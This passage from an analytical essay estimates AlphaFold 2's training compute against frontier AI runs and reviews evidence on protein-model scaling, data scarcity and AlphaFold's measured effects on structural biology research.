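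128 × 61.5 × 10^12 × 950,400 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the result is 2.2 × 10^21, and at 50% it is 3.7 × 10^21. Epoch considers an estimate accurate to within a factor of three when only the utilisation is unknown.

This figure is more likely to be too high than too low. *MegaFold* (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) profiled an open-source version of AlphaFold 3 and found that it used hardware inefficiently. A single training step launched more than 100 times as many small operations as a step of a language model of about the same size, and the graphics chips (GPUs) were often idle while ordinary processors prepared the alignments. AlphaFold 2 may have had similar problems on Google's chips, in which case it did fewer useful operations in its 11 days than the figure assumes.

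A simpler method for estimating a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) by the number of training tokens and then by six. AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters and saw about 10 million samples of 256 amino acids each in its first stage of training, so this rule gives roughly 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, about 2,000 times too little. The estimate is too low because the rule scales compute with the number of amino acids, while AlphaFold works on pairs and triangles of them. A stretch of 256 amino acids has 65,536 pairs, and a triangle update combines each pair with 256 third positions, which makes nearly 17 million triangles, so a structure predictor with few parameters can still need a lot of compute for its size.

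Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2. The true record is probably higher by now. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, a frontier run finishing in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than a million times as much as AlphaFold 2. Estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain, as Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute*, which charts the largest run in Epoch's database up to August 2026.

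Aguirre's ratio of 100,000 between GPT-4's compute and AlphaFold's looks too high, because his own range for models like GPT-4 is 3,300 to 33,000 times the AlphaFold estimate above. His ratio is about right for Grok 4. Premise 1 holds at any of these ratios.

### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 3 × 10^21 FLOP covers one training run, but DeepMind's method needed at least six networks. DeepMind trained one for the self-distillation step, then five final ones, and used the most confident of the five's predictions. If each network took a full run, the total would be 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That total excludes the versions DeepMind trained with one component removed to test what each component contributed.

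The largest unknown is how much compute DeepMind used on designs it dropped. Even if the whole project used 100 times as much compute as the final run, the total would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. The Grok 4 figure also excludes failed experiments.

Preparing the alignments also took computing time. AlphaFold's search programs run on ordinary processors, so an estimate from TPU time doesn't include them. The searches are slow but use few FLOP, since they mostly compare letters.

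Running the finished network took far more compute than training it. Jumper and colleagues report that predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes 1.1 minutes on a V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. At one minute each, 200 million structures would take 380 years on one V100, or under five months on 1,000 of them. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the total is about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 150 times the compute used for training, though this too is probably an overestimate. Most of the computation behind DeepMind's public database therefore went into running AlphaFold, and a limit on training compute alone would not cover it.

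### Later models

The models that followed used more compute, and the language models among them used much more:

| Model | Date | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | structure prediction | 3 × 10^21 | chips and time |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | 2022 | protein language model | at least 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion parameters | 2023 | protein language model | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch AI |
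| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | co-folding | about 4 × 10^22 | 256 A100 GPUs for about 20 days, at 30% utilisation |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 2024 | protein language model | 1 × 10^24 | developers' figure |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2025 | DNA language model | about 2 × 10^24 | parameters × tokens × 6 |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2026 (open release) | protein language model | 2.4 × 10^23 | developers' figure |
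| OpenFold3-preview2 | 2026 | co-folding | probably a few times 10^22 | similar design and training to AlphaFold 3 |

The figures for ESM-2 and xTrimoPGLM come from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM on 768 A100 GPUs between January and June 2023. BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0* lists Evo 2's training set as 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs. The figure for ESMC, the language model that ESMFold2 is built on, comes from Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, and the rule of six gives nearly the same result.

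OpenFold3 is an attempt by universities, companies and a US national laboratory to rebuild AlphaFold 3 as an open model. An academic team had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it from scratch to the same accuracy, but AlphaFold 3 has been harder to reproduce. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* compares OpenFold3 with AlphaFold 3 and four other open models of the same kind: Protenix-v1, Boltz-1, Boltz-2 and Chai-1. None of the five open models matches AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule. OpenFold3 comes close on most and is about level on single proteins and on proteins bound to RNA.

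The OpenFold3 team trained for 155,000 steps on 256 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A well-funded consortium could afford this, but an ordinary university group could not. As with AlphaFold 2, the training run was only part of the compute used. The team also used an open copy of AlphaFold 2 to predict two structures for each of 13 million sequences, as training data. By the rough method above, those 26 million predictions took up to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as the training itself. Some of the improvement over the team's first release came from fixing bugs, which took almost no compute. One bug made the software multiply the labels of two protein chains instead of checking whether they were the same.

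In a dataset of 361 biology models, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use on average about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. The table fits this, with AlphaFold 3 at 4 × 10^22 FLOP and the largest language models of its time at 6 × 10^23 to 10^24. Language models also have far more data to learn from, because they can train on proteins whose structures are unknown.

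Epoch also found that growth has slowed. In early 2024 it had estimated that compute for biological sequence models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported a slowdown, which Epoch later dated to about May 2021 for language models and May 2022 for specialised ones. Since those dates, compute has grown 3.7-fold a year for the largest language models and 2.2-fold for specialised models, compared with fivefold for frontier models.

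The trend is much less certain than the gap to frontier models. These rates come from only 18 language models and 17 specialised ones, and the 90% range for the specialised models runs from 1.1 to 7.4. If Epoch counts the ten largest models at any time instead of the four largest, their rate rises to 4.3, with a range wide enough to include shrinkage. The slowdown is also uncertain, because a curve without a break fits almost as well in some of Epoch's statistical checks.

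In a broader February 2026 survey of 1,196 biology models, Epoch AI found training runs from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The smallest would take about a day on one GPU. The largest would cost several million dollars, but still use about 100 times less compute than frontier runs. At the same price per operation, a run the size of AlphaFold 2's would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the models come from universities, and about one in five was adapted from an existing model instead of trained from scratch. ESM-2 is the most common starting point, with 58 models built on it, so one fairly expensive training run can save dozens of other groups from paying for their own.

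Epoch concluded that data availability and quality seem to limit progress in biology more than compute does. This is an informed judgement that the survey doesn't test. Better evidence comes from experiments where developers trained larger models, or trained the same model for longer, and measured the gains.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how a model's loss falls as its developers spend more compute. For language models it is usually a power law:

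*L*(*C*) = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*L* is the loss on examples the developers kept out of training, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, gives *α* ≈ 0.05 from the first large study of language models. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% drop. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

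Developers can use additional compute to train a model with more parameters or to train on more data. Later studies of language models found that the two should grow roughly in proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. This advice assumes that new text is available. Without it, developers have to repeat examples or enlarge the model without adding data, and both usually improve the model less.

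Similar laws hold for molecules. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) fits the formula above to protein models, using six training runs for each of three ways of encoding a protein. But in this formula the loss keeps falling towards zero for ever, so the fit can't reveal a plateau. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), which deals with models of small molecules, uses a version with a floor:

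*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

The loss stays above *L*∞ however much compute the developers add. Protein models must also have a minimum loss above zero, because evolution is partly random and no model could predict every amino acid. The largest runs in the chemistry study used only 10^19 FLOP, so the study provides no evidence about models as large as ESM3.

Biologists want to know a protein's shape or a mutation's effect, or to find a molecule that binds. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting hidden amino acids without getting better at any of these tasks, for instance by memorizing patterns specific to particular protein families. A scaling law for loss is therefore only indirect evidence that scale helps biology.

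### Gains from larger protein language models

ESMC provides the best evidence that scale helps, because its developers measured what the models had learned about structure as well as their loss. They trained models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters on sequences alone, then tested whether a very simple program could read off from a model's internal activity which amino acids touch. According to *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo's slides on the ESMC preprint, the program learned from only 20 proteins and was tested on 20,775 others. With so little training, it could hardly have learned to predict contacts by itself, so the language model must already have contained the information. For a protein of length *L*, the score is the share of the *L* most confident predictions that are correct.

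This score rose steadily with training compute. According to Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, small experimental runs predicted how well the full-sized models would do, and the trend had not flattened at 6 billion parameters. Biohub calls this "non-diminishing returns to scale", but each additional FLOP or dollar improves the score by less than the one before. The description holds only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor.

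Biohub also compares ESMC with its predecessor, ESM-2. The 300-million-parameter ESMC does about as well as an ESM-2 model with 650 million, and the 600-million one rivals an ESM-2 model with 3 billion. The ESMC models take less compute to run because they are smaller, but Biohub trained them for longer. Each saw 6.2 trillion tokens in training, while the smaller ESM-2 models probably saw about 1 trillion. By the rule of six, training took 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP for the 300-million ESMC and about 4 × 10^21 for the 650-million ESM-2, so the comparison doesn't show that better design replaced compute.

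The training data did change. ESM-2 learned from about 50 million sequences, and its scores levelled off as the models grew. ESMC learned from 2.8 billion, 56 times as many, including 2 billion from a US database of environmental samples. Yoo attributes ESM-2's plateau to its small dataset. This seems likely, but the two families also differ in design and length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

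Better language models also led to better structure predictions. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of ESMC's training compute. On FoldBench, a set of structures not in the models' training data, ESMFold2 made acceptable predictions of how an antibody attaches to its target in 50% of cases without an alignment, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with one. Each figure has an uncertainty of about two points, so the two models nearly tied. With alignments, ESMFold2 reached 53%.

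Biohub gives September 2021 as the cut-off for ESMFold2's training data, the same as for AlphaFold 3. Newer experimental structures therefore can't explain the improvement, which must have come from some mixture of more sequences, more compute and a better design. But the progress is modest for the compute used. ESMC alone took about six times as much training compute as AlphaFold 3, for a gain of six points on a problem that remains half unsolved.

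Alex Rives, who leads science at Biohub, expects the trend to continue. His interview in Latent Space's *ESM* is headlined with the claim that the "bitter lesson" is coming for proteins. The computer scientist Rich Sutton used that phrase for his observation that general methods with a lot of compute tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. The history of protein models only partly supports his observation. AlphaFold 3 dropped some of AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry and got better, but alignments, the most important piece of built-in biology, still improve ESMFold2.

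### Where larger models stop helping

The results are different for predicting the effects of mutations. ProteinGym is a collection of experiments in which laboratories made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. Without extra training, a language model estimates how probable each mutated sequence is compared with the original. Its score is the rank correlation between those estimates and the measurements, where 1 is perfect.

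Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *PROTMODERNBERT*, used this test to find out how cheaply a laboratory could train a useful protein model. They took a recent design for text models, trained it on proteins for 20 hours on 96 GPUs, and compared it with older models:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ProteinGym score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtModernBERT, early version | 140 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.327 |
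| ProtModernBERT | 140 million | 5.8 × 10^20 | 0.373 |
| ESM-2, small version | 150 million | 9 × 10^20 | 0.387 |
| ProtBERT | 420 million | 6.0 × 10^21 | 0.376 |

ProtBERT used ten times as much compute as ProtModernBERT for nearly the same score, and the small ESM-2 beat both. Compute does matter at the bottom of the range, where one version of ProtModernBERT used 4.5 times as much as the other and scored 0.046 higher. Above roughly 10^21 FLOP, data and design seem to matter more than compute.

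ProtModernBERT's compute figure is less certain than it appears in the table. The rule of six gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, while the chips, hours and utilisation that Martínez and colleagues report give about 10^21. Even the higher figure is a sixth of ProtBERT's, so the comparison between those two still holds, but ProtModernBERT's advantage over models that used closer to the same compute may disappear. Martínez and colleagues also don't estimate how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

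The plateau also appears at large compute budgets in ESM-2. Its score on ProteinGym's public leaderboard rises from 0.39 with 150 million parameters to about 0.41 with 650 million, then falls to about 0.40 with 15 billion. One possible reason is that a very large model learns which sequences evolution happened to produce in each protein family, including accidents of ancestry, and this helps little in predicting whether a new variant will work.

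AMPLIFY is a family of small models whose developers set out to show that careful choice of data can replace scale. Martínez and colleagues tested two sizes. The larger model used 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly three times as much compute as the smaller one, and was only modestly better. On one test of local structure, the smaller model scored 0.81 out of 1 and the larger scored 0.84. Pretraining on protein sequences made a much bigger difference, since the smaller model scored 0.70 without it.

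These plateaus are compatible with ESMC's steady gains. Biohub measured how much a model has learned about structure, and had vastly more sequences to train on, while ProteinGym measures something that models may be able to learn from sequences only up to a point. Both results support the same side of the argument about caps, because the models that gain from compute do so between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, far below any frontier run, and for some tasks a laboratory can get most of the benefit with less compute than AlphaFold 2 used.

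### Molecules unlike the training data

A co-folding model may do well on a test complex because its training data included a similar one. Average scores can hide this weakness, which matters to drug developers because they often work on proteins and compounds unlike any in the archive. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues designed the 2025 benchmark Runs N' Poses to detect it. They collected about 2,600 complexes of a protein and a small molecule that became public after the models' training cut-off. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 on its similarity to the closest match in the training data, comparing both the pocket in the protein and the way the molecule sits in it. They then grouped the complexes by score and measured accuracy in each group.

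Škrinjar and colleagues found that all the co-folding models they tested did well on complexes similar to something in the training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. They concluded that the models largely memorise how molecules bind. A model's success rate on a whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many familiar complexes the benchmark contains. This is also true of the ligand test on which AlphaFold 3 beat conventional software.

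The OpenFold3 Team repeated the test with newer models and generated 25 structures per complex. AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall, followed by OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1, which were close to each other. The team scored each model on the structure with its highest confidence score and on the best of all its structures. OpenFold3 trailed AlphaFold 3 by less on the second measure. It often produces a good structure but doesn't give it the highest confidence score, so a better confidence estimate might close part of the gap without any new data about binding.

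Comparing Boltz-2 with OpenFold3 gives a rough test of whether more data helps. Boltz-2, developed at MIT, had a later data cut-off, so it was trained on more experimental structures. The OpenFold3 team tested both models only on complexes that were new to both, and the two performed about equally. Boltz-2 was slightly better on complexes similar to the training data, while OpenFold3 seemed to be better on the least similar group, with similarity from 0 to 20. OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1 also matched or beat Boltz-2 on several other types of molecule.

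A few more years of archive data thus seem to have helped mainly with familiar cases, if at all. This makes sense if most new entries resemble old ones. But three groups built these models, with different code and training schedules, so other differences could have hidden a benefit from the data. A cleaner experiment would train one model twice, with and without the newer structures. The OpenFold3 team thinks its model would benefit from more data and has left that for a later version.

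More compute at prediction time helps with some difficult cases. A single attempt often fails for antibodies, but when the OpenFold3 team ran its model from up to 1,000 random starting points per complex, accuracy kept rising, though more slowly than AlphaFold 3's. Biohub (2026) reports the same for ESMFold2. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) adds that ESMFold2 can use more compute on a single attempt by running the same layers repeatedly.

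There is less evidence on training compute. Biohub reports in its model card that ESMFold2 equals or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on Runs N' Poses overall, but readers can't tell from an overall score whether it improved on the unfamiliar complexes. Isomorphic Labs claims that IsoDDE, its private successor to AlphaFold 3, improves greatly on those complexes, but outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from compute, data or design. No public experiment has yet shown that a larger training run alone makes a co-folding model reliable on molecules unlike those in its training data.

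### How soon the data would run out

A rough calculation shows why protein models have stayed so far below the frontier. In early 2024, Epoch put the stock of known protein sequences at about 7 billion. If the average sequence has 250 amino acids, that makes 1.75 trillion tokens. The study of chemical language models found that training on 20 tokens per parameter gave nearly the best result for any budget. If the same ratio holds for proteins, the whole stock is enough for a model with about 88 billion parameters, and by the rule of six its training would take:

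6 × 88 × 10^9 × 1.75 × 10^12 ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is almost exactly the size of ESM3, the largest protein model in the table. The match is partly luck, because the best ratio for proteins could be quite different, and many known sequences are near-copies of one another. Developers can also exceed this limit by repeating data. ESMC's 6.2 trillion tokens are about nine passes over its 2.8 billion sequences, assuming the same length. Still, a protein model the size of Grok 4 would need some 500 times as much compute as this calculation allows, and biologists don't have enough sequences to use it well.

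The supply of protein data is growing, but slowly by the standards of AI. Between 2022 and 2023, one large database of proteins from environmental samples grew by 20%, and the Protein Data Bank grew by 6.5%, a rate that doubles its size every 11 years. Biohub, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and other partners have committed nearly $2 billion to producing data for biological AI models, which suggests they also consider data scarcer than compute.

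DNA data is more plentiful than protein data, and training Evo 2, a DNA model, took more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the training compute of the largest biological language models kept growing 3.7-fold a year from that level, it would match Grok 4's in about four years, around 2029. Across Epoch's range of growth rates, this would take between three and eight years. A cap on training compute fixed at today's frontier could then begin to affect biology, if there were enough data and models of that size were worth training.

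## What AlphaFold changed in biological research

AlphaFold's small training budget matters to the argument about caps only if AlphaFold brought a major scientific benefit, which is premise 2. People who say it did can mean that many biologists use it, that it saves them time, that it has given them knowledge they would otherwise lack, or that patients are healthier because of it. These don't always go together. Biologists may look up a predicted structure and then do the experiment they had planned anyway, and a discovery about a zebrafish protein may never help a patient. Economists have measured use by counting citations, and new knowledge by counting papers and structures. They have very little data on time saved, and none of their large studies measures health, though some count early steps towards new drugs.

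### How widely biologists use it

DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, including those of almost all human proteins, and 560,000 more that December. Its database passed 200 million structures in July 2022. Most users look up a structure there and never run AlphaFold themselves, so citations are the best available record of use.

Experimenters adopted AlphaFold quickly. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) analysed 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank and found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 belong to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. For structures determined by cryo-electron microscopy, the share was 38.7%. Adoption grew fastest in the first years and then levelled off, as it did for many older laboratory tools.

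Fewer papers outside structural biology cite AlphaFold. Hill and Stein found that about 2% of papers on proteins in 2024 cited one of the three papers that AlphaFold's users are supposed to cite. That is a large share for such a broad field, and they suspect many users omit the citation.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a much larger count of almost 681,000 publications connected to AlphaFold, by nearly two million scientists. These totals include papers that don't cite AlphaFold themselves but cite papers that do. The same method gives between 525,000 and 612,000 publications for each of three groups of other highly cited work in structural biology, so the AlphaFold total reflects how fast citation networks grow as much as AlphaFold's own popularity. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that about 270,000 papers incorporate AlphaFold, or parts of it,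 into their methods.

### Whether it saves time

The best-documented saving is in X-ray crystallography, which produced about three quarters of the experimental structures deposited from 2017 to early 2024. The detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle), and researchers need both to calculate a structure. They usually solve this problem by molecular replacement, in which they take the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess and adjust it until it fits the data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their amino-acid sequence. When no protein that similar had a known structure, crystallographers had to use slower methods.

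An AlphaFold prediction can serve as the first guess instead. Before July 2021, researchers used molecular replacement for just under half of the X-ray structures with no detectable relative in the archive. Hill and Stein found that this share then rose by 21 percentage points. For proteins with close relatives, it was already above 90% and rose by only five to seven points. Researchers also report which starting model they used. By early 2024, this was an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the molecular-replacement structures without a usable relative and about 10% of the others, which is good evidence that AlphaFold caused the change. But the largest gains were among structures without a usable relative, which made up only 13% of all structures.

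How much time this saves is much less clear. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by DeepMind staff, lists faster structure determination among the main uses, but that doesn't show how much faster it is. Hill and Stein later surveyed structural biologists. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, quotes a later version of their paper and reports that respondents spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. If they work the same hours and solve as many structures as before, each structure takes about 15% less time. That is a useful saving, but the estimate relies on respondents' memories of how they spent their time. A better measure would be whether researchers have shortened the gap between collecting their data and depositing the structure, which is typically 11 months.

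### Why experiments have not declined

Hill and Stein found no drop in new experimental structures after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, which suggests that it did not replace experiments. Researchers deposited structures at the same rate as before, or slightly faster, and *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing them at about the same rate. For over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period, laboratories had collected the data after AlphaFold's release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

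Structural biologists probably still determine structures by experiment mainly because a prediction often doesn't answer their question. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures in which some 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were clearly out of position. Experiments can also show the shape a protein takes when bound to a particular drug, partner or metal ion, or at a particular acidity, whereas AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one default shape. Some structural biologists may also be continuing to do what they trained for, whether or not anyone still needs it. Hill and Stein take this possibility seriously, though the continued interest of leading journals counts against it.

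Structural biologists remain cautious. In the same survey, only 6% said they always or mostly trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation, while 42% said they usually don't and 29% said they never do.

### Research on proteins that gained a structure

AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information about some proteins than about others, and Hill and Stein used this difference to test whether AlphaFold led to new knowledge. They studied the 546,646 proteins for which DeepMind had published a prediction, out of about 570,000 in SwissProt, a database that specialists curate by hand. Only 8% had an experimental structure before July 2021. A prediction added little for these "solved" proteins, but for most of the others it was the first structure anyone had seen, though about 40% of SwissProt proteins had a close relative with a known structure.

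SwissProt's curators also link each protein to the papers that add solid knowledge about it. Hill and Stein removed the papers that report structures, counted the rest for each year from 2017 to 2024, and compared how the counts changed in the two groups. This method is called difference-in-differences. It uses the solved proteins to estimate what would have happened to the unsolved ones without AlphaFold. Because biologists had written far more about the solved proteins, it made sense to compare growth rates instead of absolute changes:

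effect = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

The results below divide each paper equally among the proteins it covers:

| | Solved proteins | Unsolved proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Number of proteins | 43,855 | 502,791 |
| Papers per protein, 2017–2020 | 2.50 | 0.17 |
| Yearly papers from 2022, as a share of the earlier level | 60.8% | 74.4% |

The effect is about 22% (0.744 ÷ 0.608 − 1). It is 16% if a paper counts in full for every protein it covers, and 25% if only papers about a single protein count. The gap grew over time and reached 35 to 40% in 2024. The later version of the paper gives an average of 23 to 32%.

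This increase is relative, because the number of curated papers fell in both groups but fell less for the unsolved proteins. Curators take years to work through the literature, which probably explains much of the drop. By these figures, unsolved proteins went from about 45% of the curated literature to about 50% in three years. That shift is noticeable, but most biologists evidently kept working on the proteins they already knew.

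Difference-in-differences assumes that, without AlphaFold, the two groups would have continued to grow at the same rate. Nobody can check this directly, though it is encouraging that they grew at the same rate from 2017 to 2020. But the groups are very different, and anything else that drew biologists towards neglected proteins after 2021 would look like an effect of AlphaFold. If curators processed papers on little-known proteins sooner, the gap would also appear even if research hadn't changed. The method also can't separate new research from redirected research. When a biologist drops a solved protein to study an unsolved one, the solved group loses a paper and the unsolved group gains one, so the move counts twice.

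Hill and Stein found that papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. This supports their interpretation, but only 2 to 3% of the later papers on unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold, while an effect of 22% implies that about 18% of them exist because of it. The rest of the effect must come from biologists who looked at a prediction without citing it, from work that builds on papers that used AlphaFold, or from some other change around 2021.

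The results by subject are also puzzling. Papers on what a protein does, about half of the total, rose by 16% relative to those on solved proteins. By 2024 the relative rise was between 60% and 100% for papers on disease, protein interactions, sequences and gene expression. A structure can help researchers study how proteins interact, but it is less clear why it would help them study when a cell switches a gene on.

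In a separate test, Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins on either side of 15 amino acids, the length below which DeepMind published no predictions. Research on proteins with a prediction had grown about 14-fold relative to the rest. That is too large to be believable as an effect of AlphaFold, and the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold for 2024. They don't rely on this test for the size of the effect, and it adds little to the main comparison.

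### Why adopters deposit more while the total stays flat

In *Impacts of AI in Science*, a study for the research organisation Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers instead of proteins. Google DeepMind paid for the study but did not control the analysis. The data covered 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. The pair counted researchers as adopters once they had published work building on AlphaFold 2, and matched them with other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations.

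AlphaFold adopters submitted 45 to 49% more structures to the Protein Data Bank than the comparison group. The increase in total publications was much smaller, at 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Laboratories that used AlphaFold in their methods, rather than just mentioning it, published 11.5% more.

The figure for structures and Hill and Stein's flat total could both be correct even if AlphaFold had no effect. Suppose that 100 laboratories each deposit ten structures a year. If 20 of them are growing and soon deposit 47% more, while the other 80 are shrinking and deposit 12% less, the total stays at about 1,000. If the 20 growing laboratories are also the ones that try new tools, a study of adopters will find a 47% increase over their earlier output and an even larger gap between them and the other laboratories.

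There is some evidence for this kind of selection. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu (2026) found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to incorporate AlphaFold 2 successfully into their research. Defining adopters as people who cite AlphaFold makes the problem worse, because only people who are still publishing can cite it. A structural biologist who left research in 2022 can't be an adopter but can end up in the comparison group, and matching on past publications doesn't remove this bias. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that adopters may be more innovative or have more resources. They also compared AlphaFold's adopters with people who built on other leading methods, because both groups should be selected in a similar way. AlphaFold's adopters still submitted more on almost every measure, so selection probably explains part of the 45 to 49%, but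 perhaps not all of it.

A real effect would also be hard to see in total deposits. If papers that cite AlphaFold account for about a fifth of new structures, and their authors deposit 47% more than they otherwise would, the total is only about 7% higher than it would be without AlphaFold. Quarterly deposits fluctuate, and the pandemic disrupted laboratories in the same years, so Hill and Stein could easily miss an increase of that size.

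Yu compares all structural biologists, whether or not they adopted AlphaFold, with life scientists in other fields, which largely avoids bias from who chooses to adopt it. The structural biologists' number of publications did not change, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%. This suggests that AlphaFold has affected which projects structural biologists choose, or how much interest the results attract, more than how much they publish.

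It is not clear who has gained most. Yu found that the citation gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers widened. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that the gap between universities narrowed. The 364 lowest-ranked of 500 leading universities increased their share of structural biology articles in top journals from about 24% to 30% by 2023. Most of that rise came in the two years after the first AlphaFold won its contest in 2018, before biologists had a database of predictions to use, so AlphaFold can hardly have caused it. The timing is more consistent with an AlphaFold effect in other protein research, where the same universities' share rose from 26% to 30% after AlphaFold 2.

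### Whether experimenters moved to new proteins

Some economists worry that AI makes science narrower. A model works best where it has plenty of data, so researchers who rely on it may stay close to what they already know. AlphaFold could also have the opposite effect, because a prediction makes an unfamiliar protein less risky to work on. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, conclude that experimenters stayed closer to known proteins. Sun and colleagues conclude that they moved further out. Both used the Protein Data Bank, as did the two studies that had other main questions:

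| Study | Measure of direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | share of new structures from protein families that had none before | fell 1.2 points a year until 2021, then stopped falling |
| Mohnen and Gans | yearly chance that an unsolved protein gets its first structure | 31% lower where AlphaFold predicts the whole protein well |
| Hill and Stein | average AlphaFold confidence for the proteins that experimenters solve | one point lower out of 100 |
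| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | how much adopters' structures differ from known ones | more novel than those of other researchers |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time. They estimate that by late 2024 the share of novel structures was 4.4 points higher than if it had kept falling by 1.2 points a year. But a percentage can't fall at that rate for ever, and it might have levelled off around then anyway. They also find that the change is concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, and that papers citing AlphaFold cover 38% more novel proteins than papers that don't. The citation evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers with an unfamiliar protein have no other starting model, so they have more reason to use AlphaFold. The same objection applies to the result for adopters in the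 table.

For each of 530,495 proteins, Mohnen and Gans calculated the share of amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with a confidence above 70, then tested whether research grew faster on proteins with a higher share. Compared with a protein that AlphaFold can't predict at all, a fully predicted one received 41% more new structures after 2021. For follow-up structures of proteins that already had one, the difference was 64%. Since AlphaFold predicts most proteins well, the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters is more informative. That gap is 14% for all new structures and 21% for follow-ups. These figures don't measure growth in the field's total, because the method removes any change that affects all proteins equally.

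The follow-up result is fairly convincing because it is visible in the raw counts. The result for all structures is less convincing because it appears only after Mohnen and Gans adjust for other factors, such as the spread of cryo-electron microscopy to large and difficult proteins. In the raw counts, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold predicts worst. Their evidence that AlphaFold discouraged first structures is weaker still. When they repeated the test with a pretend release date in 2016, they again found a decline, so part of the decline began before AlphaFold 2 existed.

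Jerry Qian's working paper *AI in the Lab* (2026) finds, according to Hill and Stein's summary, that structural biologists have moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, especially those that few other researchers need. Qian finds this shift within narrow classes of protein, while Hill and Stein find almost no shift in the overall average. Both results are compatible with each other and with most of Mohnen and Gans's findings. A laboratory gains little by solving the basic structure of a protein that AlphaFold already predicts well, but the prediction makes it easier to study how that protein changes shape or binds a drug. The average would barely change if some researchers left well-predicted proteins while others did more work on them.

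On balance, there is good evidence that experimenters do more detailed work on well-predicted proteins, but it is still unclear whether they now explore more or fewer unfamiliar ones. Mohnen and Gans found more structures with new shapes and bound molecules, which AlphaFold predicts poorly, but fewer with previously unseen folds. Co-folding models do badly on molecules unlike their training data, so a shortage of unfamiliar structures would hold back later models.

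The studies' findings are more consistent for biologists who use structures but don't determine them. Sun and colleagues used software to identify 248,191 papers that probably drew on structural knowledge. By 2025, the share of these papers about genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points (about 22%) above the earlier trend. Work on long-neglected human genes also rose by 29% compared with 2020. Slow curation can't explain these results because the counts don't depend on SwissProt's curators. But the increase is partly automatic, because papers on proteins without an experimental structure could hardly use a structure before AlphaFold. Such papers now enter the sample even if the researchers would have studied the same proteins anyway.

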